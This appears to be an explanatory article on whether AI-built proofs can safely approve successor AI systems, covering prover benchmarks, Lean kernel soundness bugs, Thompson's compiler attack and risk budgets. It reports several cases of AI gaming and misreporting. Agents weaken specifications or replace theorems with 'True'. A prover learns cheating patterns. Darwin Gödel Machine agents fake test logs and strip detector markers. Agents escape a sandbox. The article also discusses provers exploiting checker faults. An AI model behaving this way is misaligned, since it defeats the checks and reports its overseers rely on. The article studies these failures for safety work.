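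Tegmark and Omohundro reply that they see no reason to expect worse performance from ordinary code that reproduces what a network does. The code may be more efficient, since older methods beat networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between data points when there are few variables. Tegmark also conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into code. He points out that people can write a modest part of their knowledge as programs, while cats can't do this at all.

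The first reply assumes that someone has found code that does the same job and is simple enough to verify. A list of a trillion multiplications would reproduce a language model perfectly, but it would be no easier to verify than the original. The conjecture is plausible for skills that resemble calculation, but it has less support for skills such as recognizing a face or writing a persuasive letter, which people do well without being able to say how. A fair test would extract verified code from a network whose task nobody could already program, then compare the code with the network.

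Hatfield-Dodds also argues that someone will turn a safe tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action, passing the answer to a robot and repeating this in a loop. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the hardware would also require a proof for the program containing the loop. This would stop the user only if the specification covered the robot's actions and no other available hardware would run the program without a proof.

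## What AI provers can prove and what it costs

In 2009, before AI could help with large proofs, the developers of seL4 published a proof that its code meets its specification. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years and the proof at roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle, more than 20 for each line of code. At that rate, verifying a million lines of new code would take more than 2,000 person-years. A verification chain might need that much work for every successor, so it is practical only if AI systems do nearly all the proving.

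Language models did poorly on seL4 at first. GPT-4 had the best early result, proving 27% of a sample of 340 theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model on seL4's own proofs, and it proved 52% of a different sample of 660. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that recognized a seL4 theorem but could not correctly use `wp`, a specialized command that the human proof relies on.

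### New mathematics

Provers have since advanced quickly in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an early version of its model Astra had solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments, and staff helped write them up and formalize them in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the ten Lean proofs contains `sorry`, Lean's marker for an unproved step.

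The cost of Astra's solutions to ten open mathematics problems is unclear. OpenAI said that finding them would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing model, apparently for all ten, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, takes the figure to be for each problem. He also points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

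In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which used a swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

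Only some of these proofs could be used in a verification chain. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because someone had found a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. A kernel would reject a formal proof with such an error. Nobody has independently confirmed the results as a whole.

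The model settled about 9% of the problems, if each family settled one. That is impressive for research mathematics, where a solution to any of 4,000 open problems is welcome. But a chain needs a proof of the particular theorem about its next successor, and proving other theorems doesn't help.

AI can also formalize existing mathematics in bulk. By July 2026, *EconCSLib* (2026) contained Lean versions of 24 papers in economics and computation, four of them partial, with 986,391 lines in total. Humans had not yet finished checking that the Lean statements match the papers.

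### Code with proofs

Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, explain how proofs about software differ from proofs in mathematics. A mathematical theorem usually concerns objects that a library already covers. A theorem about a program concerns functions and data types that the programmer has just defined, so the library has no theorems about them. Most of a proof about a program is routine and follows the structure of the code, but a few steps require facts that appear in neither the program nor the specification.

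AI provers now handle small programs well. Tegmark's figures for writing both code and proof come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which reports 27% success in Lean and attributes this low score mostly to models having trained on mathematics rather than code. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, Tegmark reported that success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. By October 2026, Yao and colleagues' CoCo-Prover was solving up to 100% of the problems in single-function Lean benchmarks. It was given the programs and only had to write the proofs, so this result is more comparable to Tegmark's 96% than to his 27%.

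Larger programs are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 real software projects, with 2,705 specifications in all. An agent had 90 minutes to write the code for a project and prove every specification in Lean. The best of four configurations, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Every configuration failed on the same ten projects, even when given the code and asked only for the proofs.

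GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Its failures clustered in certain projects, where many specifications depended on the same few facts that the agent never found. Nine of its 16 unfinished projects still had more than ten specifications to prove. Projects have about 63 specifications on average, so if the failures had been independent, GPT-5.5 would have completed almost no projects.

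CoCo-Prover later solved 60.5% of the proof-only tasks in Vero, which would be 26 of the 43 projects. GPT-5.5 had solved 25. The two tests had different budgets, so comparing them doesn't show how much the provers improved. But complete success on single functions clearly hasn't carried over to whole projects.

Yao and colleagues focus on cost because a large project may need hundreds of proofs. Their system tries low-cost automation first, then chooses how much effort a language model should spend on each remaining goal. This cut costs by up to 30.9% compared with the strongest competing system. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on faults in real software and found that token use depended on how much formal work the agent had to do. With one verification tool, an agent that had to deliver a verified fix from start to finish read about 438,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 200,000 for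 the unaided baseline. Using about twice as many tokens seems acceptable for important software, although these were repairs to existing programs.

### Large programs verified mainly by AI

The closest recent counterpart to seL4 is the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) directed Claude agents that wrote nearly all of the Rocq proof. The proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It covers several processors running at once, interrupts and power failures, and parts of it cover programs that run on the kernel. One theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

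The table compares this project and another from 2026 with their human predecessors.

| Project | Proving done by | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | People | 9,300 lines of code, 200,000 of proof | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 kernel | AI agents, directed by two people | 6,657 lines of code, 1.27 million of specification and proof | 102 days |
| CompCert, first version | People | 42,000 lines of code and proof | About 3 person-years |
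| CompCert, translated into Lean | AI agents, directed by one expert | 149,038 lines of code and proof to translate | About six weeks |

Even if both researchers worked on xv6 every day, they spent less than 0.6 person-years on it, about one thirty-fifth of the effort for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two kernels differ and the xv6 project could build on methods developed after 2009. The xv6 theorems also don't guarantee that the system makes progress, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem about `echo`. They don't rule out one program leaking data to another, either.

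Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent for several computers. The computation was probably worth more. The agents read 174 billion tokens, nearly all of them already stored from earlier requests. Even at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost more than $17,000.

The project also needed expert supervision. The researchers designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and they typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter. Early on, agents sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier. Near the end, the researchers asked whether all the work was complete, and an agent replied that the theorem about surviving a power failure was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which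 the researchers hadn't read in full.

The translation of CompCert, the verified C compiler, needed less technical help. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction. People had already found the difficult ideas, because the agents had a complete human proof to follow, but the agents still made serious mistakes. The first review found 1,091 theorem statements that they had replaced with `True`, which is trivial to prove.

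### Finding the missing fact

Many programs need a lemma, a smaller theorem that helps to prove the main one. Here is a version of the doubling program that keeps a running total:

```lean
def go : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     total => total
  | n + 1, total => go n (total + 2)
```

The call `go n 0`, which starts from a total of 0, should return 2n. A prover that tries to prove this by induction gets stuck because it can assume that `go n 0` is 2n, but `go (n + 1) 0` reduces to `go n 2`, which the assumption doesn't cover.

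The solution is to prove a more general claim, that `go n total` equals total + 2n for every total. `go (n + 1) total` reduces to `go n (total + 2)`, which by assumption is total + 2 + 2n, or total + 2(n + 1). The general claim is easier to prove because the induction can use a stronger assumption, but the claim isn't in the original specification, so the prover has to find it.

In a large program, such lemmas depend on other lemmas. For each project, Ye and colleagues took one of GPT-5.5's complete proofs and counted how many lemmas deep each specification's proof went. Other agents, writing both the code and the proofs, proved 83.9% of the specifications that had needed no lemmas in GPT-5.5's proof and 50.6% of those that had needed a chain of four or more. In completed projects, lemmas typically made up over 70% of the proof.

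Dividing the work well can keep each proof manageable. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, and only 14 of the proofs were longer than 500 lines.

### Solvers that run out of time

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, avoid much of this step-by-step work by sending each claim to an automated solver. The programmer adds hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats, and the solver works out the rest of the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts both tools with Lean, where the prover has to find the steps itself.

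The solver searches by rules of thumb and gives up after a time limit. Changing a variable's name or adding an irrelevant fact can alter the order of the search, so the solver may fail to prove a claim it previously proved in two seconds, even though the claim is still true. For a programmer, this is an inconvenience that another hint can fix. In a verification chain, it could block a safe successor because of a change unrelated to safety.

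Many claims about real programs are also beyond automated provers. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) tested agents on claims from verified programs, allowing three hours for each claim. It chose these claims partly because automated provers can prove few of them.

Agents can reduce the dependence on automation by writing proofs that people would find too laborious to write. In the xv6 project, they replaced commands that search for an argument with the argument itself, and Rocq checks the resulting proofs faster.

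### Repairing proofs after a change

Changing a program can break existing proofs about it. The xv6 proofs refer to exact memory addresses, so even a small change to the code affects proofs throughout the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the project and could measure the repair time for 25 of the updates. The median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The 25 repairs together took 39.5 hours, less than 2% of the agents' total time.

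Most of these repairs were mechanical. The longest took 12.2 hours and followed a change that moved much of the code and added a new check, which altered a specification. A correction to the mathematical model of the processor took 10.9 hours. Changing specifications was the slowest part of the project because many other proofs relied on those specifications. While working on the `echo` theorem, the researchers repeatedly found a specification too weak, strengthened it and tried again, and each round took about an hour.

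These figures are encouraging for a successor that differs from the current system in a few places. They are weak evidence about one with a new design, for which most of the old proofs would be useless.

Moving to another prover has also become easier. After finishing xv6 in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate everything into Lean. The result was about half as long, and Lean checked it about five times as fast. A chain that needed to switch provers might therefore be able to bring its existing proofs along.

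### When no proof turns up

A failed search for a proof may mean that the successor is unsafe, that the proof needs a new idea, or that time ran out. The xv6 project had examples of the first two.

In one case, the agents couldn't prove that a function was allowed to change the record of a process's parent, because the function didn't take the lock that protects this record. This bug was one of 11 that the project found in xv6.

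In another case, the kernel seemed to have a similar flaw but was safe. When it loads a program, it reserves memory at the addresses listed in the program file, and it crashes if one of them is already in use. One address near the top of the range is always in use, so a malicious file could apparently crash the system by listing every address up to that one. But the kernel sets aside real memory for each address, and the machine runs out of memory long before loading gets near the top. A prover that missed this argument would have failed on this safe code just as it did on the real bug.

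A search for counterexamples can tell some of these cases apart. CoCo-Prover includes an agent that examines failed attempts and tests concrete values to see whether the goal is false. Vero accepts proofs that no program could meet a specification, and such proofs exposed several errors while Ye and colleagues were preparing the benchmark. But if the system finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, people still don't know whether the successor is safe.

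Giving an agent more time sometimes helps. In Vero, Claude Opus 4.8 was still writing proofs when its 90 minutes ended, whereas GPT-5.5 had mostly stopped making progress. An agent can also get stuck on its own mistaken assumption. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that it often helped to have the agent write down the state of the work and let a new agent continue from there.

If every attempt to verify the successor fails, the chain stalls and the current system stays in place. People can then pay for a longer search or ask for a successor that is easier to verify, though an easier one can be less efficient. In five cases in Vero, agents replaced an algorithm with a simpler, somewhat less efficient one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications for their own versions but only 201 for the originals.

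### Whether provers can keep up with successors

The chain can continue only if the most complex system that generation n can verify is at least as complex as generation n + 1. If V(n) is the first quantity and C(n + 1) the second, the condition is:

V(n) ≥ C(n + 1)

An early advantage is not enough if the complexity of successors grows faster than the complexity provers can handle. Suppose the first system can verify something ten times as complex as its successor. If the complexity provers can handle then grows by half each generation while the complexity of successors doubles, the advantage shrinks by a quarter each time. The ninth successor would be barely simple enough to verify, and the tenth would be too complex.

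Proving a kernel correct certainly takes less human labor than it used to. The proof of seL4, a kernel of several thousand lines, took 20 person-years in the 2000s, while the proof of xv6, also several thousand lines, took two people 102 days in 2026. It is less clear that provers can now handle larger programs. xv6 has fewer lines of code than seL4, although its proof covers concurrency and much more of the hardware.

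The condition already fails if the successor is a neural network as large as the models that helped verify xv6 and the specification concerns the successor's behavior.

The condition is much easier to meet when the specification concerns only what a successor can do to the machine it runs on. The xv6 proof includes a theorem that ordinary programs can't corrupt the kernel, whatever instructions they contain. The theorem is proved by induction, since each instruction either leaves the program within its limits or hands control back to the kernel. The general part of this proof takes about 41,000 lines and applies equally to a short script and to a program that no person could understand. Here C(n + 1) is effectively the complexity of the kernel, which doesn't have to grow. This approach suits Omohundro's early specifications about hardware and resources, but not the later ones about the outside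 world.

A theorem can also stay the same while the system improves. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* relied on this for a compiler that compiles itself. Wang and colleagues tested something similar by giving GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve their compiler while preserving the theorem that its translations are correct. Astra produced 106 versions that passed the full check. The one the researchers selected cut the running time of 29 test programs by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert. Some of that gain may have come from translating the compiler into Lean. In a parallel trial on the Rocq version, Astra completed 40 versions, the best of which cut running time by 2.3%. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) also reports that agents found faster versions of existing programs and proved them equivalent to the old ones.

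In such cases, how much must be proved depends more on the size of each change than on the size of the whole system. Verifying a chain of modest changes to conventional software therefore looks feasible now, with people supervising the specifications. But the successors that most need verification will probably change much more at each step.

Nobody seems to have measured which side of the condition grows faster. No agreed measure of complexity covers both programs and neural networks, and lines of code are a poor substitute because a short program can need a very long proof. The benchmarks and budgets used to test provers also change each year. A direct test would give each new generation of models the same budget to verify the same large programs, plus the software that people were building for the next generation. This would still measure only the part of the successor that people had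 written as code.

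## Errors in the checker and in what it rests on

A proof from an untrusted AI is useful only if the checker's acceptance shows that the theorem is true and means what people think it means. Everything that must be correct for this to hold is called the trusted base. A verification chain relies on much of the same trusted base at every step, so one fault can affect every later generation.

### What an accepted proof depends on

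| Layer | Example of a fault | Effect on later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Two axioms contradict each other | Every successor has a valid proof of safety, including the dangerous ones |
| Kernel | It skips a necessary check | A prover that finds the gap can get any successor approved |
| Compiler and runtime | They make the kernel behave differently from its source code | The same, although the kernel's source is correct |
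| Operating system | It gives the kernel one file and installs another | People run a successor about which nobody has proved anything |
| Hardware | The processor gets some calculations wrong | A random error affects one approval, but a design error affects every generation that uses the chip |
| Human reading | People misunderstand the theorem | Every successor meets a requirement that people didn't intend |

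Repairing a fault in the checker doesn't undo the approvals it has already given. Suppose generation 12 is approved through a gap in the kernel, and its own approval step accepts everything. Repairing the original kernel at generation 20 would make no difference, because the later systems no longer use it. People would have to recheck the old proofs with the repaired kernel and then go back to generation 11. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) recommends such a recheck for security-critical software. People can do all this only if they have kept the old proofs and systems and still control which system runs.

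### Soundness errors in proof assistants

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false statement, and a single one is enough to prove anything. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration that used Lean, describes such bugs as rare but not unknown. Lean has had them, and according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, so have Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

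Some false proofs don't come from errors in the kernel. Lean has an optional shortcut that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. On October 31, Irving (2025) reported that the compiled code and the kernel gave different values for the same 64-bit number, and that combining the two results proved a contradiction. Another Lean user wrote a fix within five hours.

The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 also relied on compiled code. It used a function for cutting up text whose compiled version didn't match its mathematical definition. Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. Lean records the use of compiled code as an extra axiom, so listing the axioms a theorem depends on shows whether its proof used compiled code.

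Listing the axioms doesn't reveal a fault in the kernel. For proofs from people or AI systems that may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. According to Lean's manual, comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep harmful code from affecting the rest of the system. It then exports the proof as data, has the kernel check it again outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement. For more assurance, people can also run the proof through separately written checkers, such as nanoda and lean4lean.

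Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs. People had found at least five of them with the help of AI:

| Fixed | Found by | Cause | What else would stop the false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel didn't check some definitions for undefined variables | Comparator |
| July 28 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel didn't check some parts of a definition that later disappeared | An up-to-date version of nanoda |
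| August 21 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | The answer to a question could depend on which questions the kernel had answered before | Nanoda |
| August 21 | The same | The kernel misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| August 21 | The same | A counter overflowed and corrupted the computer's memory | Any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

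According to Lean (2026), the July 22 bug posed no new danger, because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The July 28 bug was more serious because it also worked against comparator, according to Lean's notes on the repair. Lean's August 10 list of repairs includes another bug of this kind.

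On July 25, Kumar, who worked on CakeML and the Botworld agent, published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple number sequence. The proof was false, but Lean accepted it and reported no extra axioms. A week-old version of nanoda accepted it too. The proof exploited a fault in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to Lean's kernel on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report. Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug a week earlier. According to the Lean team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

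The repairs were mostly simple. The developers added the missing checks and changed how the kernel stores earlier answers. According to Lean's notes, they also began requiring a newer version of an outside library the kernel uses for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in older versions could lead to false results in rare cases.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that at least one of the faults, the problem with stored answers, already existed in version 4.28.0, five versions before the repair. According to Lean's notes on the August bugs, ordinary source code would not trigger them, since all three need a deliberately constructed input. This is reassuring for a mathematician checking her own work, but a verification chain has to accept proofs from systems that may construct such inputs.

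### Why an optimizing prover is different

People make many mistakes in proofs, but they usually try to prove things they have good reason to believe. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects cases in which the proof was wrong but the theorem was true. For example, when German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired the mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. She worked on them for three years and was able to fix all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems.

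A prover in a verification chain may be asked to prove a false claim, such as that the tank controller with t = 97 is safe. A false claim has no valid proof, so any proof the checker accepts must exploit a fault in the checker or in what it rests on. The same is true of any accepted proof that an unsafe successor is safe, and unsafe successors are the ones people most need to reject.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose one in a billion attempts to prove a false claim happens to trigger a fault. A person who makes 1,000 attempts has about a one in a million chance of triggering it. A prover that makes 10 billion attempts has a more than 99.99% chance, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

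Developers often train provers by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards any trick that gets a bad proof accepted. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover that learned such tricks. Its developers found nine patterns of cheating in files that Lean compiled successfully. They wrote a program that rejects fakes by comparing the structure of each submission with that of the original problem.

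*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes another loophole. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked, and the usual warning about unproved steps didn't appear. The paper recommends using the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final evaluation, so that training never rewards a prover for exploiting such loopholes.

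Rute (2025) wrote in December that AI systems had only rarely exploited quirks in Lean to make a bad proof look good. By the following July, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, was less optimistic. In a comment quoted by Brossard, he said of the Collatz bug that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting faults in kernels.

### Thompson's compiler attack

A fault can also survive without appearing in anyone's source code. Ken Thompson explained how in 1984, in his acceptance speech for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* presents the attack as a precedent for AI safety. It works on compilers written in the language they compile. Suppose the attacker's target is a proof checker:

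1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that it recognizes the proof checker and adds a back door while translating it.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that the compiler also recognizes its own source code and adds both changes while translating that.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source and installs the resulting compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source code.

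The back door now exists only in the machine code, so anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the proof checker will find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source doesn't help, because the installed compiler recognizes that source and produces another altered compiler, and this can continue for any number of generations.

If each generation in a verification chain uses tools that the previous one built, an alteration to one tool can spread to later generations. For example, a theorem that a compiler's source code is correct normally applies to every version the compiler produces from that code. But if an altered compiler produced the first version, the theorem doesn't apply to that version, and the alteration carries over to the versions that follow.

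A proof about the machine code, like those for Milawa and xv6, would rule out such an alteration. But people still need a trustworthy checker for that proof, and some other compiler has usually produced the checker.

### Comparing independent compilers

The known defense is to use a second, independent compiler and compare the results. Let A be the installed compiler, s its source code and B a compiler from a different developer. The test is:

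```
first  = B(s)       # B translates the source of A
second = first(s)   # the result translates the same source
again  = A(s)       # A translates its own source
compare second with again, byte by byte
```

`first` and A usually consist of different machine code because B translates source code differently. But if A has not been tampered with and B translates correctly, `first` and A both do exactly what s describes. They then produce the same output from the same input, so `second` and `again` are identical. If A contains Thompson's alteration, `again` contains it too, but `second` doesn't unless B adds the same alteration.

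B can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it translates s correctly. The method also requires A to always give the same output for the same input. If a compiler includes the date in its output, for example, the results will differ for a harmless reason.

A match shows only that the installed compiler corresponds to its source, so people still have to read or verify the source. The two compilers also have to be independent, because an AI that wrote both could have put the same alteration in each. People could avoid this by keeping a compiler from before the chain began.

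### Very small checkers

One way to reduce errors in the kernel is to make it smaller. Metamath, the library that Tegmark and Omohundro used to measure progress in AI proving, has an especially simple logic. A checker written in about 350 lines of Python can check all of the library's roughly 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. HOL Light is also small enough to summarize on one page, according to *Let there be HOL Light*.

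Lean's kernel does much more. It processes definitions of new kinds of objects, such as the rules for "even" in the doubling example, and several of the 2026 bugs were in that part. A simpler kernel leaves out such features, but proofs have to spell out more steps. Milawa's first checker was so simple that one proof was too large to build.

A small checker also reduces only one layer of the trusted base. The 350 lines of Python depend on a Python interpreter, which is a far larger program, and on an operating system and a processor.

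### Several independent checkers

People can also require several checkers to accept each proof. A disagreement between independent kernels can expose bugs that neither would reveal alone (Lean, 2026, slides). If the checkers disagreed about a successor's proof, the current system would stay in place while people investigated.

Different checkers often have related faults, so adding a second checker gives less protection than it would if their faults were independent. Nanoda shared one of the kernel faults that OpenAI's models found, and lean4lean had the Collatz fault because its developers had copied that part of the official design. If two checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that both would accept it would be 1 in 10,000 if their faults were independent, but about 1 in 1,000 if a tenth of the first checker's faults also existed in the second.

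The Collatz case also shows that a prover with information about which checkers people use can search for a proof that exploits a different fault in each. Using checkers with unrelated faults may therefore not be enough protection. Adding checkers still makes such a proof harder to find, but they need to be up to date, and it helps if their designs differ as much as possible.

Lean's Kernel Arena tests many checkers on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject. Tests can expose a fault, but showing that none remain requires a proof about the checker.

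### Verified checkers

Such a proof can show that a checker never accepts a false theorem, as Davis and Myreen's did for Milawa. This is harder to prove for a checker with as many features as Lean's. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes a checker written in Lean, so people can state and prove theorems about it. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Its verification is still in progress, which is why it could contain the Collatz fault.

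Even a complete proof might not have covered some of the other faults. The overflowing counter was in the runtime, so a proof about the kernel's method would not have included it. The proof of the checker also needs a checker. Using a second one with a different logic and different developers prevents an unsound checker from approving itself, but people then have to trust the second checker at least once.

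### Reading the theorem

Checkers can't verify that a theorem means what people intended. The check marks in Lean's editor show only that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. The file can also change what the symbols mean, according to Lean's manual, so a theorem may not mean what it appears to mean. It may also depend on assumptions stated earlier in the file, which could contradict each other.

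Comparator limits this by starting from a trusted copy of the statement, which the prover can't alter. People still have to write or review that copy and every definition it uses. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader of OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 would have to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of mathematics. But OpenAI had marked the review as done by AI agents, not by people. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that the catalog of Lean proofs for OpenAI's October manuscripts lists the review status as unchecked.

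### What people still have to trust

Comparator also depends on its sandbox, because Lean proofs can contain programs that run while Lean is building them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment that the company had tested. Kang and Kim describe how the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out. A safer design would have the prover hand over only a finished proof as data, so that the checking computer never runs the prover's code. A fault in the program that reads the data could still let an attacker in.

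Suppose people combine this design with every other remedy, so that they require several verified checkers, build them with independent compilers, run them on different makes of processor and review the theorem themselves. They still have to assume that the axioms don't contradict each other, that no false proof can get past all the checkers and machines, and that the theorem describes the real system and says what they meant.

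These assumptions limit how much confidence a proof can justify. If people think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the trusted base contains an exploitable fault, the proof alone can't show that a successor has only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of violating its specification. The real risk may be much lower if the prover is honest, since most successors with flawed proofs could still be safe. People have much less reason to expect this if the prover searches for faults.

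## Approving successors without a full proof

Most changes to today's AI systems come with no proof, so a strict verification chain would reject them and keep the current system. People who want to go ahead anyway can rely on test scores, on statistical tests that limit the risk of a wrong decision, or on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a stronger prover.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

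The original Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. In 2025 researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI built a version that runs tests instead. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model tools and instructions. It can rewrite the program but not the model. According to *Darwin Gödel Machine*, each round goes like this:

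1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more.
4. In the main experiment, an agent that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the top two tried another 140.

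A new agent can be accepted without beating its parent. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score at first, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have blocked them.

Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. The new program also raised the SWE-bench score of a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

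The Polyglot result shows one weakness of choosing agents by score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. An agent that solves 31% of tasks on average will often score 6 or 7 points higher or lower on a sample of 50, so the top scorer among dozens of agents probably got its score partly by luck.

A more serious weakness is that an agent can raise its score without doing what people wanted. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents that wrote logs of tests they had never run, then read the logs and believed their code had passed. The developers asked the system to fix this and scored it with a detector that looked for special markers in the agent's output. Some agents removed the markers, although their instructions forbade it, and one of them got a perfect score. The developers noticed because they had kept a record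 of every change to the code.

The agents could not edit the archive or the rules for choosing parents, but they could edit the code that produced the markers. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

None of these scores measured safety. A successor that wrote excellent code but leaked its users' passwords would have scored well, and its descendants could have inherited the flaw.

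### Risk budgets

A more careful gate would limit the chance of accepting an unsafe change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can work indefinitely. The false-acceptance rate at step n, written δₙ, is the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is unsafe. Scrivens requires two things:

- **Bounded risk.** The false-acceptance rates add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many steps.
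- **Continued usefulness.** The probabilities of accepting safe changes add up to infinity, so the gate never effectively closes.

The total risk is finite only if the rates fall quickly enough. The table gives the average number of unsafe changes a gate accepts if every proposed change is unsafe.

| Steps | 1% at every step | 1% divided by n | 1% divided by n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.0155 |
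| 1,000 | 10 | 0.075 | 0.0164 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.144 | 0.0164 |

The total for 1/n² stays finite because, from n = 2 on, each term is less than 1/(n − 1) − 1/n. Adding these differences cancels everything except the first and last terms, so the whole sum is less than 2 (about 1.645). The total for 1/n grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. But it grows so slowly that someone planning a million steps might accept it.

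### Why a strict test stops accepting safe changes

Suppose a test gives each proposed change a score. Unsafe changes score 0 on average and safe ones score 1, but both vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The gate accepts every change that scores above some threshold. To accept fewer unsafe changes, people have to raise the threshold, which also excludes safe ones:

| Unsafe changes accepted | Threshold | Safe changes accepted |
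|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 9.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 0.0087% |

If the false-acceptance rate follows the schedule 1%/n², the gate will accept an average of only about 0.25 safe changes in total, so it will usually accept none. This is true even if it runs forever and every proposal is safe.

Scrivens proves a general version. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate examines, then, under mild conditions, the probability of accepting a safe change obeys

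P(accept a safe change) ≤ C × δₙ^β

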